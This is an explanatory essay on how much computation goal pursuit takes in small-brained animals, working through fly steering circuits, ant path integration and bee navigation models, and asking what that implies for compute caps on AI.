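# Goal pursuit in small-brained animals and the computing power it takes

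## The claim and the terms it rests on

A worker honeybee has a brain of about one cubic millimetre, with just under a million neurons. She leaves the hive, finds flowers that are sometimes several kilometres away, gathers nectar and pollen, and flies home, correcting her course when the wind pushes her off it. This is goal pursuit, behaviour that keeps moving towards an end state and corrects itself when disturbed. Flies, ants, spiders and worms show it too, some with only a few hundred or a few thousand neurons.

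Neuroscientists like such animals because their nervous systems are small enough to map cell by cell. Roboticists like them because a machine that found its way so well on so little hardware would be light and cheap to run. The same animals also figure in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), where the question is how much computing a system needs in order to pursue goals, as opposed to knowing a great deal or coping with many kinds of task. In its full form the argument has five steps:

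1. Small brains pursue goals robustly, in surroundings that are messy and changeable.

2. Small brains do little computing.

3. So goal pursuit is computationally cheap.

4. Broad knowledge and generality are not cheap. Generality means the range of different tasks and surroundings in which one system can succeed, including ones that played no part in shaping it.

5. The same holds for trained AI systems: there too, pursuing goals takes little computation, while knowledge and generality take a lot.

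A compute cap is a legal or agreed limit on the computation that goes into AI. If step 5 is right, a cap would limit a system's knowledge long before it limited its pursuit of goals. In that case, plans for "tool AI", meaning AI that never combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, could not rely on a cap alone.

No single publication seems to make the whole argument. The numbered version above assembles parts from entomology, neuroscience, the psychology of learning, machine learning and philosophy. *Are Transformers Truly Foundational for Robotics?* (Marshall and Barron, 2024) comes closest. It compares the honeybee with the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's large language models. Marshall and Barron put the bee at fewer than a million neurons and, extrapolating from the fruit fly, fewer than half a billion synapses (the connections between neurons). They note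 that this is enough for foraging, coordinating with hive mates and raising the next generation. A bee can fly without practice and learns to navigate proficiently in about twenty minutes of structured flight around the hive. A transformer for a robot usually needs internet-scale training data, then more training on the particular task.

This covers the first three steps and a good part of the fourth. Marshall and Barron do not argue for the fifth, and their work is awkward support for it, because they think transformers give only a "facsimile" of autonomy. They conclude that engineers should copy the insect. Marshall has a stake in that conclusion through his post at Opteran, which builds robot control on insect principles. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence*, a 2024 preprint, also compares insects with language models, but disclaims any computational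 equivalence between them. It adds that a genome of roughly 100 million base pairs is enough to grow an insect nervous system, because the genes encode rules of development rather than individual connections.

Some neuroscientists draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same animals. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* compares pursuing goals with vision. Seeing feels effortless, and after the discoveries of the 1960s about how the visual cortex is organised, computer scientists expected to build a seeing machine out of separate modules. For decades the results were brittle. On this view, purposeful behaviour looks easy only because hundreds of millions of years of evolution have made animals good at it. This is a serious objection to the word "cheap" in step 3, though it doesn't change the fact that the bee's brain is small.

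### Four grades of goal pursuit

A worm crawling up a food gradient and a spider working out a detour to its prey both pursue goals. The argument is much more interesting if it holds for the spider, so it helps to distinguish four grades of goal pursuit.

The simplest grade is *feedback control*. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a set value and switches the heating on or off according to the difference. The target can be outside the thing that moves. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) uses the sunflower, which turns through the day guided by sunlight, as a model case of a goal-directed system, and classes only some such systems as agents. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a millimetre long, steers along chemical gradients and belongs at least in this grade.

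An animal has *a goal held internally* when its nervous system holds the end state, as ongoing activity or as memory, and the animal steers by it when it cannot see or smell the goal. A bee several kilometres from the hive, for example, cannot see it. Experimenters can test for this grade by removing or shifting outside cues and watching whether the animal keeps to its course. Keeping to the course shows that the animal has a target, but not that it has any idea what it will gain on arrival.

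In the strict sense used by psychologists, an action is *goal-directed* only if it depends on both the link between the act and its outcome and the current value of that outcome. If an animal keeps working for something it no longer wants, its behaviour is not goal-directed in this sense, however persistent and skilful it is.

*Planning over unseen steps* means choosing a sequence of moves by working out where they would lead before making any of them, even though some stages are out of sight. To build this ability into a machine, an engineer would add a simulator of possible actions and their results to the feedback loop. The small-brained animals usually proposed as candidates for this ability are jumping spiders, which can approach prey by stealth and by roundabout routes.

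These grades are not cumulative. Planning requires some knowledge of what actions bring about, so it depends on the act-outcome knowledge that the strict sense requires. Holding a goal internally, however, does not imply any of the other grades. An ant could keep a precise homeward direction and follow it to a nest that had become worthless.

### The devaluation test

Outcome devaluation is the standard test of whether an animal is goal-directed in the strict sense. *Investigating habits* describes an early version by the psychologist Adams. Rats learn to press a lever for food. The experimenter then pairs that food with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until the rats develop an aversion to the food. Finally, the rats return to the lever, which now delivers nothing.

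The lever delivers no pellets during the test because a rat that got a nasty pellet after each press could learn afresh to press less. Without pellets, a drop in pressing has to come from what the rat already knows, which is that this lever brings that food and that the food is now bad. Rats with a moderate amount of training do press less. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* recounts that this effect disappears after a great deal of training, and the rats keep pressing. Psychologists call this a habit, meaning that the sight of the lever triggers the press and the outcome no longer affects it.

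*Stimulus control of habits* shows that rats can keep working for food they no longer want. After lithium chloride made them sick, rats in that experiment ate far fewer of their sucrose pellets, but in an unrewarded test they pressed the levers as much as rats whose pellets had never made them sick. Once the levers delivered pellets again, they pressed less than the other rats.

*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a companion test, in which the experimenter breaks the link between act and outcome by starting to give the animal the same food whether or not it presses. An animal that has kept track of what its pressing achieves will then press less.

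Failing the devaluation test is weaker evidence than passing it. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that if the procedure has not made the outcome worthless, a person who keeps responding for good reasons will be wrongly classified as acting out of habit. They are writing about research on people, and it is harder still to be sure that sugar has lost its appeal for a bee.

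The broad definition of "goal-directed" includes sunflowers, while the strict one excludes even a rat that has been overtrained to press a lever. Showing that insects are goal-directed in the broad sense therefore doesn't support conclusions about beings that weigh up outcomes.

### Who counts as an agent

Philosophers have tended to model agency on human intentional action and then, as Elisabeth Pacherie observes, found it difficult to give a positive account of anything simpler. In *Why people are atypical agents* (2002), the philosopher and economist Don Ross instead proposes simple, feedback-governed systems such as insects as the prototypes of agency. On his view, people are agents only "by extension", as countries or corporations are.

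His reason comes from economics, where an agent is anything with consistent preferences. In *The Economic Agent*, Ross (2012) requires that preferences be transitive, so that anything preferring x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. He also requires that an agent that once gives up y and something else to get x will never give up x and that same extra thing to get y. People often break such rules, for example by resolving to save and then spending. In *The economic and evolutionary basis of selves*, Ross (2006) argues that a person is therefore one economic agent only for short stretches, whereas a whole insect corresponds fairly closely to a single agent for life, without apparent reversals of preference.

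The reversal is attractive, but it supports the argument about computing less than it seems to. Ross's definition covers only the pattern of choices, not the machinery behind them, so a firm with no neurons of its own qualifies as easily as a beetle. Whether real insects' preferences are that steady is also a question for experiments.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello sets a much stricter standard for agency in *The Evolution of Agency*. His agents are feedback systems too, but they make informed decisions about how to reach their goals and then monitor their progress. He requires evidence of flexible action towards a goal in novel circumstances, including the ability to act or refrain. In his scheme, goal-directed agency begins with early vertebrates, for which lizards are the living model, and *C. elegans* does not qualify. According to emptywheel's *Free Will, Agency, and Evolution*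 (2023), a commentary on the book, he finds it hard to imagine that a worm with so few neurons has a goal at all, let alone pursues one flexibly.

Ants, spiders and bees are harder cases for Tomasello. In *Die Evolution des Handelns* (2024), the German edition of the same book, he grants that anthills, webs and the bees' messages about nectar are at least as complex as anything a primate does. But what controls the behavior matters more to him, and he thinks evolved biology controls it in these animals. A squirrel, by contrast, has an inborn urge to hide nuts but must judge for itself where to hide a particular nut at that moment. He also allows that ants, spiders and bees make some individual decisions, though these are few and tightly constrained.

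Recent work on insects makes that concession look too small. *Cognitive primitives of the insect brain* (Waddell and Park, 2025) describes fruit flies that take longer to choose between two odour concentrations when the concentrations are closer. It also describes honeybees that decline to attempt especially hard discriminations, and bees that learn a relation such as "same" or "different" and apply it to images they have never seen. The fruit fly result rests on a lenient definition of deliberation, which Waddell and Park measure as the delay between sensation and action, because a slow circuit could also cause that delay. The bee results do not depend on this definition, and they come close to what Tomasello himself asks for.

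The definition of agency matters to the five-step argument. If steady feedback or consistent choice is enough for agency, it follows almost at once that goal pursuit takes little computing power, but a thermostat would already show this and we would learn little about AI. If agency requires flexible choice, the conclusion is more informative but needs evidence from insects to support it. Evidence about the upper three grades therefore matters most.

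### Neurons, operations and three kinds of cost

*Arthropod spatial cognition* (Pfeffer and Wolf, 2020) collects the insect counts in the table below. The mouse and human figures are the usual ones from neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's method of dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei.

| Animal | Neurons | Remark |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* (roundworm) | 302 | Whole nervous system |
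| *Megaphragma* (tiny wasps) | Under 10,000 | In one species only 215 brain neurons have a nucleus |
| Fruit fly | About 100,000 | Older estimate; the complete brain map of 2024 has nearly 140,000 |
| Honeybee (worker) | About 810,000 | Roughly 340,000 of them in the mushroom bodies, which link sights and smells to reward or punishment |
| Mouse | About 70 million | |
| Human | About 86 billion | |

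The figure of 215 counts only the neurons that keep their nucleus. Most of that wasp's neurons lose theirs before adulthood and go on working without one, so the animal uses more than 215 neurons to fly, mate and find hosts.

Neuron counts are a rough guide to computing power and a poor guide to intelligence. Bigger bodies have more sensory surface and more muscle, and need more neurons to serve them, regardless of the animal's cognitive ability. In the honeybee, some 430,000 neurons are in the optic lobes, where they process input from the eyes. Pfeffer and Wolf conclude that the absolute number of neurons is a poor indicator of cognitive power, and that cell density and the pattern of connections also matter.

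Computer scientists measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with a decimal point. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, so it measures speed rather than the total amount of computation. Estimating a bee brain's FLOP/s from its synapses requires assumptions about how much arithmetic one synaptic signal is equivalent to, and estimates differ widely.

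Running compute, the computation a finished system uses while it acts, is easier to calculate for an artificial network. A transformer performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight (the adjustable numbers that training sets) for each token, or word fragment, it processes. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, so it needs about 800 billion FLOP per token, or 16 trillion FLOP/s at twenty tokens a second.

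Training compute is what goes into learning beforehand. Each training token costs about three times as much as a token at run time, because the network must also work backwards through its layers to find out how to adjust every weight. Meta reports training on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 FLOP × 405 billion weights × 15.6 trillion tokens ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The model would have to process some 47 trillion tokens in use before running it had cost as much as training it.

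Search cost is broader than either, covering all the work of finding a design that succeeds, whether by evolution, training or engineering. For the bee, the three differ greatly. Her brain takes little to run, and she learns her surroundings in minutes, but Marshall and Barron concede that evolution "pretrained" animal brains over hundreds of millions of years, across tens of millions of species and many trillions of individuals, on a scale that no computer could match. They answer that engineers can skip this process and copy the finished brain. Training a network from scratch offers no such shortcut. The search for circuits that pursue goals draws on the same training budget as the accumulation of knowledge, and it may take a great deal of computation even if the resulting circuit needs almost none to run.

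## How a fly holds a goal direction and steers towards it

A hungry, warm fruit fly will often pick a seemingly arbitrary compass direction and walk along it for hundreds of body lengths, even if nothing it can see or smell lies that way. This behaviour, called menotaxis, is about the simplest case of a goal held internally. A fly that keeps the sun 70 degrees to its left isn't walking towards the sun, so its brain must keep some record of the angle it is trying to hold.

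The central complex is the region of the insect brain that tracks heading, holds a goal direction and produces steering signals. Some sixty years ago the biologist Mittelstaedt suggested that brains might steer as a servomechanism does, by measuring the angle between the current and desired directions and turning by an amount that depends on that error. Modellers later worked out how neurons could do this, and anatomists found cells with suitable wiring. The review *Olfactory navigation in arthropods* presents the idea as a hypothesis from models and anatomy. Two papers published together in *Nature* in February 2024 then tested it in walking flies. They are *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, by Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues at Rockefeller University, and *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, by Westeinde, Kellogg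 and colleagues at Harvard and Stanford. In the first title, "allocentric" means relative to the world, as north is, and "egocentric" means relative to the body, as left is.

### A compass and a goal in the same coordinates

Both teams fixed the fly in place and let its legs turn a small foam ball floating on air. A camera tracked the ball, and a bright vertical bar on a surrounding screen moved whenever the fly turned, just as a distant landmark like the sun would appear to move. The teams had bred the flies so that chosen neurons made a protein that fluoresces when calcium rises, as it does when a neuron is active. Through a window cut in the head, a two-photon microscope recorded the glow several times a second while the fly walked.

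EPG cells represent the fly's heading. They form a ring, and at any moment one sector is much more active than the rest. This "bump" of activity moves round the ring as the fly turns, like a compass needle. According to Rockefeller University's *How fruit flies control the brain's "steering wheel"*, neuroscientists discovered these compass neurons in 2015 and showed a few years later that flies with defective ones cannot walk straight in an arbitrary direction. The bump's position for a given heading varies between flies. With the bar straight ahead, it may be at the top of the ring in one fly and at the bottom in another.

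FC2 cells carry the goal. They lie in columns across a neighbouring structure, the fan-shaped body, where each column stands for a direction, and they have a bump too. While a fly walks steadily towards its goal, heading and goal are the same angle and both bumps stay still, so a recording cannot show which bump tracks heading and which tracks the goal. Mussells Pires and colleagues separated heading from goal by suddenly moving the bar 90 degrees and holding it there for two seconds, which looked to the fly as if it had been spun round. The EPG bump moved by about 90 degrees, while the FC2 bump on average stayed put. The fly then turned until the bar was back where it had been.

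These averages come from few trials, 14 from five flies for EPG and 17 from seven flies for FC2. The team kept only jumps where the fly was walking a straight course beforehand, returned to it afterwards and gave a clear signal, which left 7% of the total. Some selection is reasonable, since a fly that doesn't return may have changed its goal. When the team dropped the two behavioural requirements, 59% of trials qualified and the results were generally the same.

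The bump could stay still when the goal does merely as a by-product of steering, so the team tested whether moving the bump would change the fly's heading. They gave FC2 cells a light-sensitive channel, CsChrimson, which activates a neuron under a laser, and alternately lit two spots about half the width of the fan-shaped body apart, for 30 seconds each time. If position in the fan-shaped body encodes the goal, flies should have switched between two nearly opposite headings. Across 16 flies, the two headings differed by 166 degrees on average, against 173 degrees predicted from where the laser had landed. Ten control flies without the channel showed no such switching. The direction that a given spot produced, relative to the bar, varied from fly to fly, as expected if the goal uses the same internal compass as the heading, which is aligned differently in each fly. Flies that were standing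 still beforehand took longer to reach the predicted heading or were less likely to reach it.

### Comparing the two angles

The fly compares its heading with its goal in PFL3 cells. Mussells Pires and colleagues treat the 24 cells as twelve pairs, one for each of twelve columns. In each pair, one cell sends its output to the right side of the brain and the other to the left. On each side, the PFL3 cells contact neurons that run down to the nerve cord and control turning. Both cells in a pair receive the same goal signal, but their heading signals differ because the wiring shifts the compass signal in opposite directions for the two cells.

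A simplified model shows why this is enough. Measure all angles clockwise. Let H be the heading, G the goal, D the size of the shift, and φ the direction that a column stands for. Each cell adds a heading wave and a goal wave, then squares the sum:

right cell = [cos(φ − H − D) + cos(φ − G)]²

left cell = [cos(φ − H + D) + cos(φ − G)]²

Now average over all the columns. Each squared cosine averages to ½, and twice the product of two cosines averages to the cosine of the angle between them. So

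R = 1 + cos(G − H − D)

L = 1 + cos(G − H + D)

R − L = 2 sin(G − H) sin(D)

The fly turns right when R − L is positive and left when it is negative. The squaring is needed because, without it, each group would add up cosines around a full circle, which gives zero whatever the fly's heading.

Suppose D is 67.5 degrees, the value in Westeinde and colleagues' model, and the goal is 60 degrees clockwise of the heading. Then R = 1 + cos(−7.5°) ≈ 1.99 and L = 1 + cos(127.5°) ≈ 0.39. The difference is 1.60, a strong command to turn right. Once the fly has turned halfway, the difference is 0.92. When it faces the goal, R and L are both 1.38, so the command is zero. If it overshoots, the difference becomes negative and the fly turns back to the left.

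With the goal 180 degrees away, R and L are both 1 + cos(112.5°) ≈ 0.62, so the command is again zero, although the fly is facing exactly the wrong way. If the fly drifts slightly to either side, the command turns it further in that direction, away from the wrong heading. But the command is weak there, and at 170 degrees it is only a fifth as strong as at 60.

Estimates of the shift, D, vary. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, which uses a map of neurons and the synapses between them (a connectome), describes a shift of two columns, or about 90 degrees. Mussells Pires's team estimated an average of 67.5 degrees from the wiring but 48 degrees from fitting their recordings. The difference hardly matters in the simplified model, because D changes how hard the fly turns but leaves the balance point at the goal. It appears only in the factor sin(D), which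 is 1, 0.92 and 0.74 for those three values. A modelling paper, *Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex*, reaches a similar conclusion using a simpler wiring pattern than the real one. It also notes that modellers disagree about whether the left-right difference sets the speed of a turn or the probability of turning each way.

The model that Mussells Pires and colleagues fitted to their recordings has the same skeleton but differs in three ways. The goal wave counts for less than the heading wave, with a weight of 0.63. The preferred angles of the 24 cells come from the connectome, where they are unevenly spaced. And instead of a square, the model uses a curve called a softplus:

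firing rate = 29.2 × ln(1 + exp(2.17 × (x − 0.7))) spikes per second

where x is the weighted sum of the two waves. The square has an unrealistic feature, which is that it responds as strongly when both inputs are at their lowest as when both are at their highest. With the softplus, a cell fires at about 63 spikes per second when heading and goal both suit it, about 12 when the heading suits it and the goal is opposite, and hardly at all when both are opposite. In spite of the uneven wiring, the heading at which the fitted model stops turning matches the goal on average, with a standard deviation of 0.06 degrees.

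The fit accounts for 95% of the variation in the cells' averaged responses, but only about 30% of the variation in their firing from one 20-millisecond interval to the next. The team attributes most of the rest to randomness in the spikes. Westeinde and colleagues independently found that the goal changes how strongly the cells' spiking depends on heading, but found no such trend in the cells' voltage. The nonlinear step therefore seems to need no special machinery beyond the cell's ordinary conversion of voltage into spikes.

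### Tests of the circuit

In the Rockefeller recordings, the difference between the two sides appeared about 100 milliseconds before the turn, as it should if it drives turning. It lagged about 200 milliseconds behind the fly's change of heading, which matches the known delay of the compass signal. Stimulating PFL3 cells on one side for two seconds made flies turn towards that side in all but 8% of trials. Doing the same to PFL1 cells, which look similar but have different wiring, produced no significant turning.

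Mussells Pires and colleagues then devised a memory task. A tethered fly felt wind from a fixed direction for 30 seconds and turned to face it. The wind stopped, and the experimenters jumped the bar by 180 degrees, so that a fly that simply kept walking would go the wrong way. Flies typically turned back towards where the wind had come from, and some did so for all six wind directions tested. The team then blocked the output of roughly ten of the 24 PFL3 cells. On average, these flies held between 0.55 and 1.33 fewer of the six directions than control flies, about what the model predicts for a partial loss. The effect was borderline in the first run of the experiment and strong in the second. A larger deficit would have been more convincing, but the genetic tools did not reach all the PFL3 cells.

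Silencing the EPG cells in the same task disrupted one grade of goal pursuit but not another. The flies still turned into the wind while it was blowing. A system simpler than the compass can do this, because feedback control needs only a sensation of wind on one side or the other. Once the wind stopped, the flies no longer went back to its direction, so the compass matters for pursuing a goal that the fly can no longer sense.

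### Facing exactly the wrong way

According to the simplified model, a fly facing directly away from its goal should turn slowly. Westeinde and colleagues tested this by jumping the bar 180 degrees and found that flies turned at least as fast as they did after 90-degree jumps, so something other than PFL3 must also help them turn.

They traced the help to a related cell type, PFL2, which receives almost the same inputs but with the heading shifted by 180 degrees. With D = 180°, the simplified model gives PFL2 an output of 1 − cos(G − H). This is zero when the fly faces its goal, 0.5 when it is 60 degrees off, and 2, the maximum, when it faces directly away. Imaging in 33 flies showed this pattern, with the least activity at the goal and the most opposite it. PFL2 cells connect to both sides of the brain, so they cannot favour a turn to the left or right. When the team stimulated them, flies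 turned, often in an unpredictable direction, and those that had been walking forwards stepped backwards.

In the team's model, PFL2 cells push a downstream neuron into the steeper part of its response curve, where it amplifies any left-right difference that PFL3 supplies. When the fly faces exactly 180 degrees from its goal, there is no difference to amplify, so the model adds a little random noise, which starts the fly turning one way or the other. The fly turns fast when it is far off course and more gently when it is close. Engineers call this adaptive gain, and it avoids a common problem with simple controllers, which either correct large errors slowly or tend to overshoot small ones. The evidence for PFL3's role is less direct than the evidence for PFL2's, because the team had no genetic line that marked only PFL3 cells and inferred their activity from a line that marked both types.

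### How many cells it takes

Besides the 24 PFL3 cells, the usual counts are about 50 EPG cells, about 40 Δ7 cells, which relay most of the heading signal to PFL3, and a dozen PFL2 cells. There are also several dozen FC2 cells. The total is roughly 200 neurons, or about 0.15% of the neurons in the fly's brain.

If the heading and goal waves are already available, one update of the simplified model takes 71 operations: 24 additions, 24 squarings, 22 more additions to total the two groups, and one subtraction. At 100 updates a second, which is faster than the circuit's delays would justify, that comes to about 7,000 FLOP/s. This is the arithmetic needed to solve the steering problem with the model. The fly's brain does more, because a real neuron does far more than one addition. A later section gives an estimate for the whole brain.

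The two hundred cells are strong evidence that holding a goal direction and steering towards it takes little computing power, but the evidence covers only those two tasks. The count excludes the visual system that finds the bar, the cells that keep the compass bump moving correctly, the nerve cord that turns a steering signal into leg movements, and whatever decides which direction the goal should be. The cells also steer by direction alone. Returning to a particular place requires distance as well, which ants and bees get by path integration, a running sum of each stretch of their journey.

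### Where the goal comes from

FC2 cells signal the goal but probably don't store it. Mussells Pires and colleagues sometimes saw the FC2 bump drift while the fly's longer-term course seemed unchanged. They suggest that the memory may be in the strengths of the synapses onto FC2 cells or in some molecular change inside the cells, neither of which calcium imaging would show. FC2 cells may not be the only ones that signal a goal, since Westeinde and colleagues count dozens of cell types in the fan-shaped body with suitable anatomy.

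The wind task shows that half a minute's experience can set a goal that lasts for minutes. The best evidence so far on how a fly updates its goal comes from Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026), in *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*. Their flies walked in darkness with a steady wind, in a virtual world containing a corridor of apple cider vinegar odour, usually 50 millimetres wide. The flies followed one edge of the corridor, whereas the standard account of odour tracking predicts that they would reflexively surge upwind on smelling the odour and cast from side to side on losing it. They entered, left after about five seconds, wandered outside in clean air and then came back by a fairly direct route, sometimes from hundreds of millimetres away. Their return paths were far shorter than random paths built from the same flies' runs and turns.

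The flies seemed to remember the direction back to the edge. When the experimenters tilted the corridor by 45 degrees and then removed it while a fly was outside, the fly kept heading in the direction that had previously brought it back, even as this carried it hundreds of millimetres from where the odour had been. The team's behavioural model updates the memory at each entry:

new memory = (a × old memory) + (b × current heading)

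where a and b are weights. Removing this memory from the model badly impaired its tracking. Real flies updated faster than the model did. After a fly had learned one tilted corridor, a single session in which odour arrived whenever it happened to walk in the direction needed for an oppositely tilted corridor was enough to improve its tracking of that one.

Siliciano and colleagues also imaged EPG and FC2 cells together in six flies. Inside the odour, the FC2 bump followed the fly's current heading. Outside it, the bump began to point towards the edge several seconds before the fly turned that way. Silencing either cell type impaired the returns. So the FC2 signal first described in flies holding one arbitrary course also carries a goal that changes repeatedly within a single walk. The team proposes a storage mechanism, still a hypothesis, in which odour-responsive cells running across the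 fan-shaped body store the fly's heading in adjustable synapses as the fly crosses the edge, and other signals retrieve it once the fly is outside.

The fly sets this goal from experience, but only a devaluation test would show whether it is goal-directed in the strict sense. A fly that keeps walking towards a vanished odour has had no further evidence about where the odour is, and it has not learned that the odour is worthless.

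A brain also has to settle how firmly to pursue a goal. In Westeinde and colleagues' recordings from single cells, only 157 of 701 quarter-turn jumps and 91 of 624 half-turn jumps were included in the analysis of corrected jumps. The voltage of PFL2 and PFL3 cells changed more when a steadily walking fly corrected a jump than when a wandering fly ignored one. The team models the firmness of pursuit as a single number that scales the cells' inputs. The higher the number, the more the fly keeps to its goal instead of exploring. What sets the number is unknown.

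### When cues and goals conflict

When the bar jumps, the fly's eyes signal that it has turned, but its legs signal that it hasn't. In the jumps that the Rockefeller team analysed, the EPG compass followed the visual signal. In the odour experiments, a memory conflicted with an instinct. Flies have an innate tendency to walk upwind, but they walked downwind to get back to a corridor lying across the wind. When Siliciano and colleagues silenced the compass cells, flies often wandered off upwind instead. The memory also lost influence when it became unreliable. When the team replayed a fly's earlier sequence of odour pulses regardless of where it was walking, the downwind bias soon faded and the fly drifted back towards heading upwind.

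This kind of circuit has more trouble with two goals at once. Adding two equal cosine waves gives a single wave that peaks halfway between them. In the simplified model, a fly with goals 90 degrees apart would walk between them and reach neither, and two opposite goals would cancel out. However, stimulating FC2 cells in one part of the fan-shaped body reduced activity in other columns, especially those further away, and Mussells Pires and colleagues suggest that this inhibition keeps a single goal active at a time. None of the three studies tested flies with two remembered goals to choose between, or with wind and a visual landmark that disagreed after the fly had learned to use both.

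## How ants and bees find their way home and back to food

An ant looking for her nest on a bare salt pan needs to know both direction and distance, whereas a fly holding a course needs only direction. The nest entrance is a small hole, and she will walk past it if she doesn't know when to stop. Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* make foraging trips of up to 1,200 metres, according to *Path integration in a three-dimensional world*, and then head straight home instead of retracing their winding outward path. They do this by path integration, which means keeping a running sum of the directions and distances they travel.

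### Adding up the journey

The ant gets her direction mainly from the sun's position and the pattern of polarised light in the sky. If she walks a distance d on a bearing θ, measured clockwise from north, she moves d × sin θ east and d × cos θ north. Adding these up over all the legs of her trip gives her position relative to the nest. Reversing the signs gives the home vector, an arrow from the ant to the nest.

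| Leg | Position afterwards | Home vector afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m north | 50 m north | 50 m, due south |
| 40 m east | 40 m east, 50 m north | 64 m, bearing 219° |
| 20 m south | 40 m east, 30 m north | 50 m, bearing 233° |

The ant has walked 110 metres, but her nest is only 50 metres away to the southwest. Two running totals are enough to guide her back, however long and winding the trip, so she doesn't need to remember each leg of it.

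The same heading error leaves an ant further from the nest the longer her run home. If she sets off three degrees wrong, she ends up 2.6 metres from the nest after a 50-metre run and 63 metres from it after 1,200 metres. A constant compass error cancels out, because an ant that misreads every bearing by three degrees on the way out misreads her homeward bearing by the same amount. An error that changes between the two journeys does not cancel, so it takes her off course.

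Random errors also partly cancel if the ant has a compass, because she takes a fresh bearing from the sky at every step. If her bearing is off by a random degree or so in each metre she walks, she is typically about 17 centimetres to one side after 100 metres. If she had no compass and worked out her bearing by adding up her own turns, each mistake would shift the direction of the rest of her journey, and she would typically be about 10 metres off.

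*Uncertainty about nest position influences systematic search strategies in desert ants* explains that small errors in measuring direction or distance, or in adding up the measurements, can put the end of an ant's home vector well away from the nest. Lee and Kim (2013), in *Neural population coding of movement direction for path integration*, cite earlier findings that desert ants underestimate the distance they have travelled, and by more on longer trips. An ant that reaches the end of her home vector and finds no nest searches around that point, so the estimate only has to bring her close.

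### Measuring distance in steps

In an experiment published in 2006, biologists from Ulm and Zürich changed the length of desert ants' legs to test how the ants measure distance. They trained ants in Tunisia to walk along a 10-metre channel from the nest to a feeder. There they caught the ants and either glued pig bristles to their legs as stilts or cut the legs off at mid-shin, leaving stumps. They then gave each ant a piece of food to carry, put her in a longer, parallel channel, and recorded where she stopped running steadily, turned round and began pacing back and forth in search of the nest. The table gives the median distance at which 25 ants in each group searched.

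| Legs | Altered at the feeder | Altered before the outward walk |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10.20 m (not altered) | |
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Stumps | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

Ants whose legs were altered before the journey home walked too far if their steps became longer and stopped short if their steps became shorter. Once they had also walked out on the altered legs, they got the distance right again. These results are what we would expect if ants counted their steps. They probably don't count in any literal sense, but something in them adds up strides.

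The stilts also rule out the explanation that ants simply run for a fixed time. The stumps alone could not, because ants on stumps walked at 0.14 metres a second instead of the usual 0.31, and would also have stopped short, at about 4.6 metres, if they had walked for the usual time. Ants on stilts walked at 0.29 metres a second, slightly slower than normal, so they would have stopped at about 9.5 metres after the usual time, but they went on to 15.

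The sizes of the errors fit less well than their directions. Video of other ants showed that stilts lengthened the stride by only about 14%, which predicts a search at roughly 11.6 metres. The team raised the prediction to 14.25 metres, closing most of the gap, by assuming that ants on stilts ran much faster than the filmed ants did on average. A 2007 follow-up that corrected for body size and stride rate predicted that the shortest-legged ants would cut their journey by 28%, but they cut it by 44%.

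*Two distance memories in desert ants* describes how the ants measure distance by optic flow, the movement of the ground's image across the eye, as well as by their steps. Experimenters can block the optic flow measure by covering the lower part of the ants' eyes, but they can't stop a walking ant from measuring distance by its steps.

### Where speed and direction enter the bee's brain

A flying bee measures distance by optic flow rather than by counting steps. Stone, Webb and colleagues (2017), in *An anatomically constrained model for path integration in the bee brain*, proposed a circuit in the central complex that combines this signal with the compass. They based it on the wiring and electrical responses of cells in a tropical sweat bee, *Megalopta genalis*. Le Moël, Stone and colleagues (2019), in *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation*, described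 the same circuit layer by layer.

The circuit gets the bee's heading from 16 cells that respond to polarised light, each with a preferred heading. They feed 16 more cells, which feed eight compass cells with preferred headings 45 degrees apart. The compass cells inhibit each other, which settles their activity into a smooth wave around the circle. Two cells, one on each side of the brain, signal speed by firing faster with faster optic flow. One responds best to movement 45 degrees to the left of straight ahead, the other to movement 45 degrees to the right. Together they register sideways drift as well as forward motion, so the circuit still works when wind pushes a bee in a direction she isn't facing.

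Both signals meet in 16 memory cells, eight on each side. A memory cell gains activity in proportion to speed, but the compass cell for its direction inhibits it, so it gains least when the bee flies that way. Leaving out the left-right pairing, a cell that stands for direction θ changes at each moment by

speed × [1 − cos(θ − heading)]

Over a whole journey, these changes add up to

total distance flown + (length of home vector) × cos(θ − direction of home)

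The first term is the same for every cell, so the differences between cells carry the home vector. In the three-leg journey above, the eight cells end at:

| N | NE | E | SE | S | SW | W | NW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60.5 | 70 | 102.9 | 140 | 159.5 | 150 | 117.1 |

The southwest cell has the highest total, about 50 above the average of 110, and home is 50 metres to the southwest.

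Sixteen steering cells compare this wave with the compass, much as the fly's steering cells compare a goal direction with it. As the bee flies home, the totals that grew least on the way out grow most, until all are equal at the nest and no direction stands out. The simulated bee then loops around the spot, so the model produces a search without a separate rule for it.

The circuit has 74 cells in all. Schreiber, Wunderlich and colleagues (2024), in *Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation*, ran a version with four compass cells, eight memory cells and eight steering cells on a brain-like chip. On long trips, the memory cells reached their maximum firing rate, which distorted the direction sent to the steering cells. The simulated bee then took a bent path home but still arrived.

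Each of the 16 memory cells needs a subtraction, a multiplication and an addition per update, or 48 operations in total. At 100 updates a second, that comes to about 5,000 FLOP/s, similar to the figure for the fly's steering. Tuning the network took more work. Schreiber and colleagues ran 320 generations of 15 simulated bees, or 4,800 flights, which took half an hour because the chip runs a thousand times faster than a brain.

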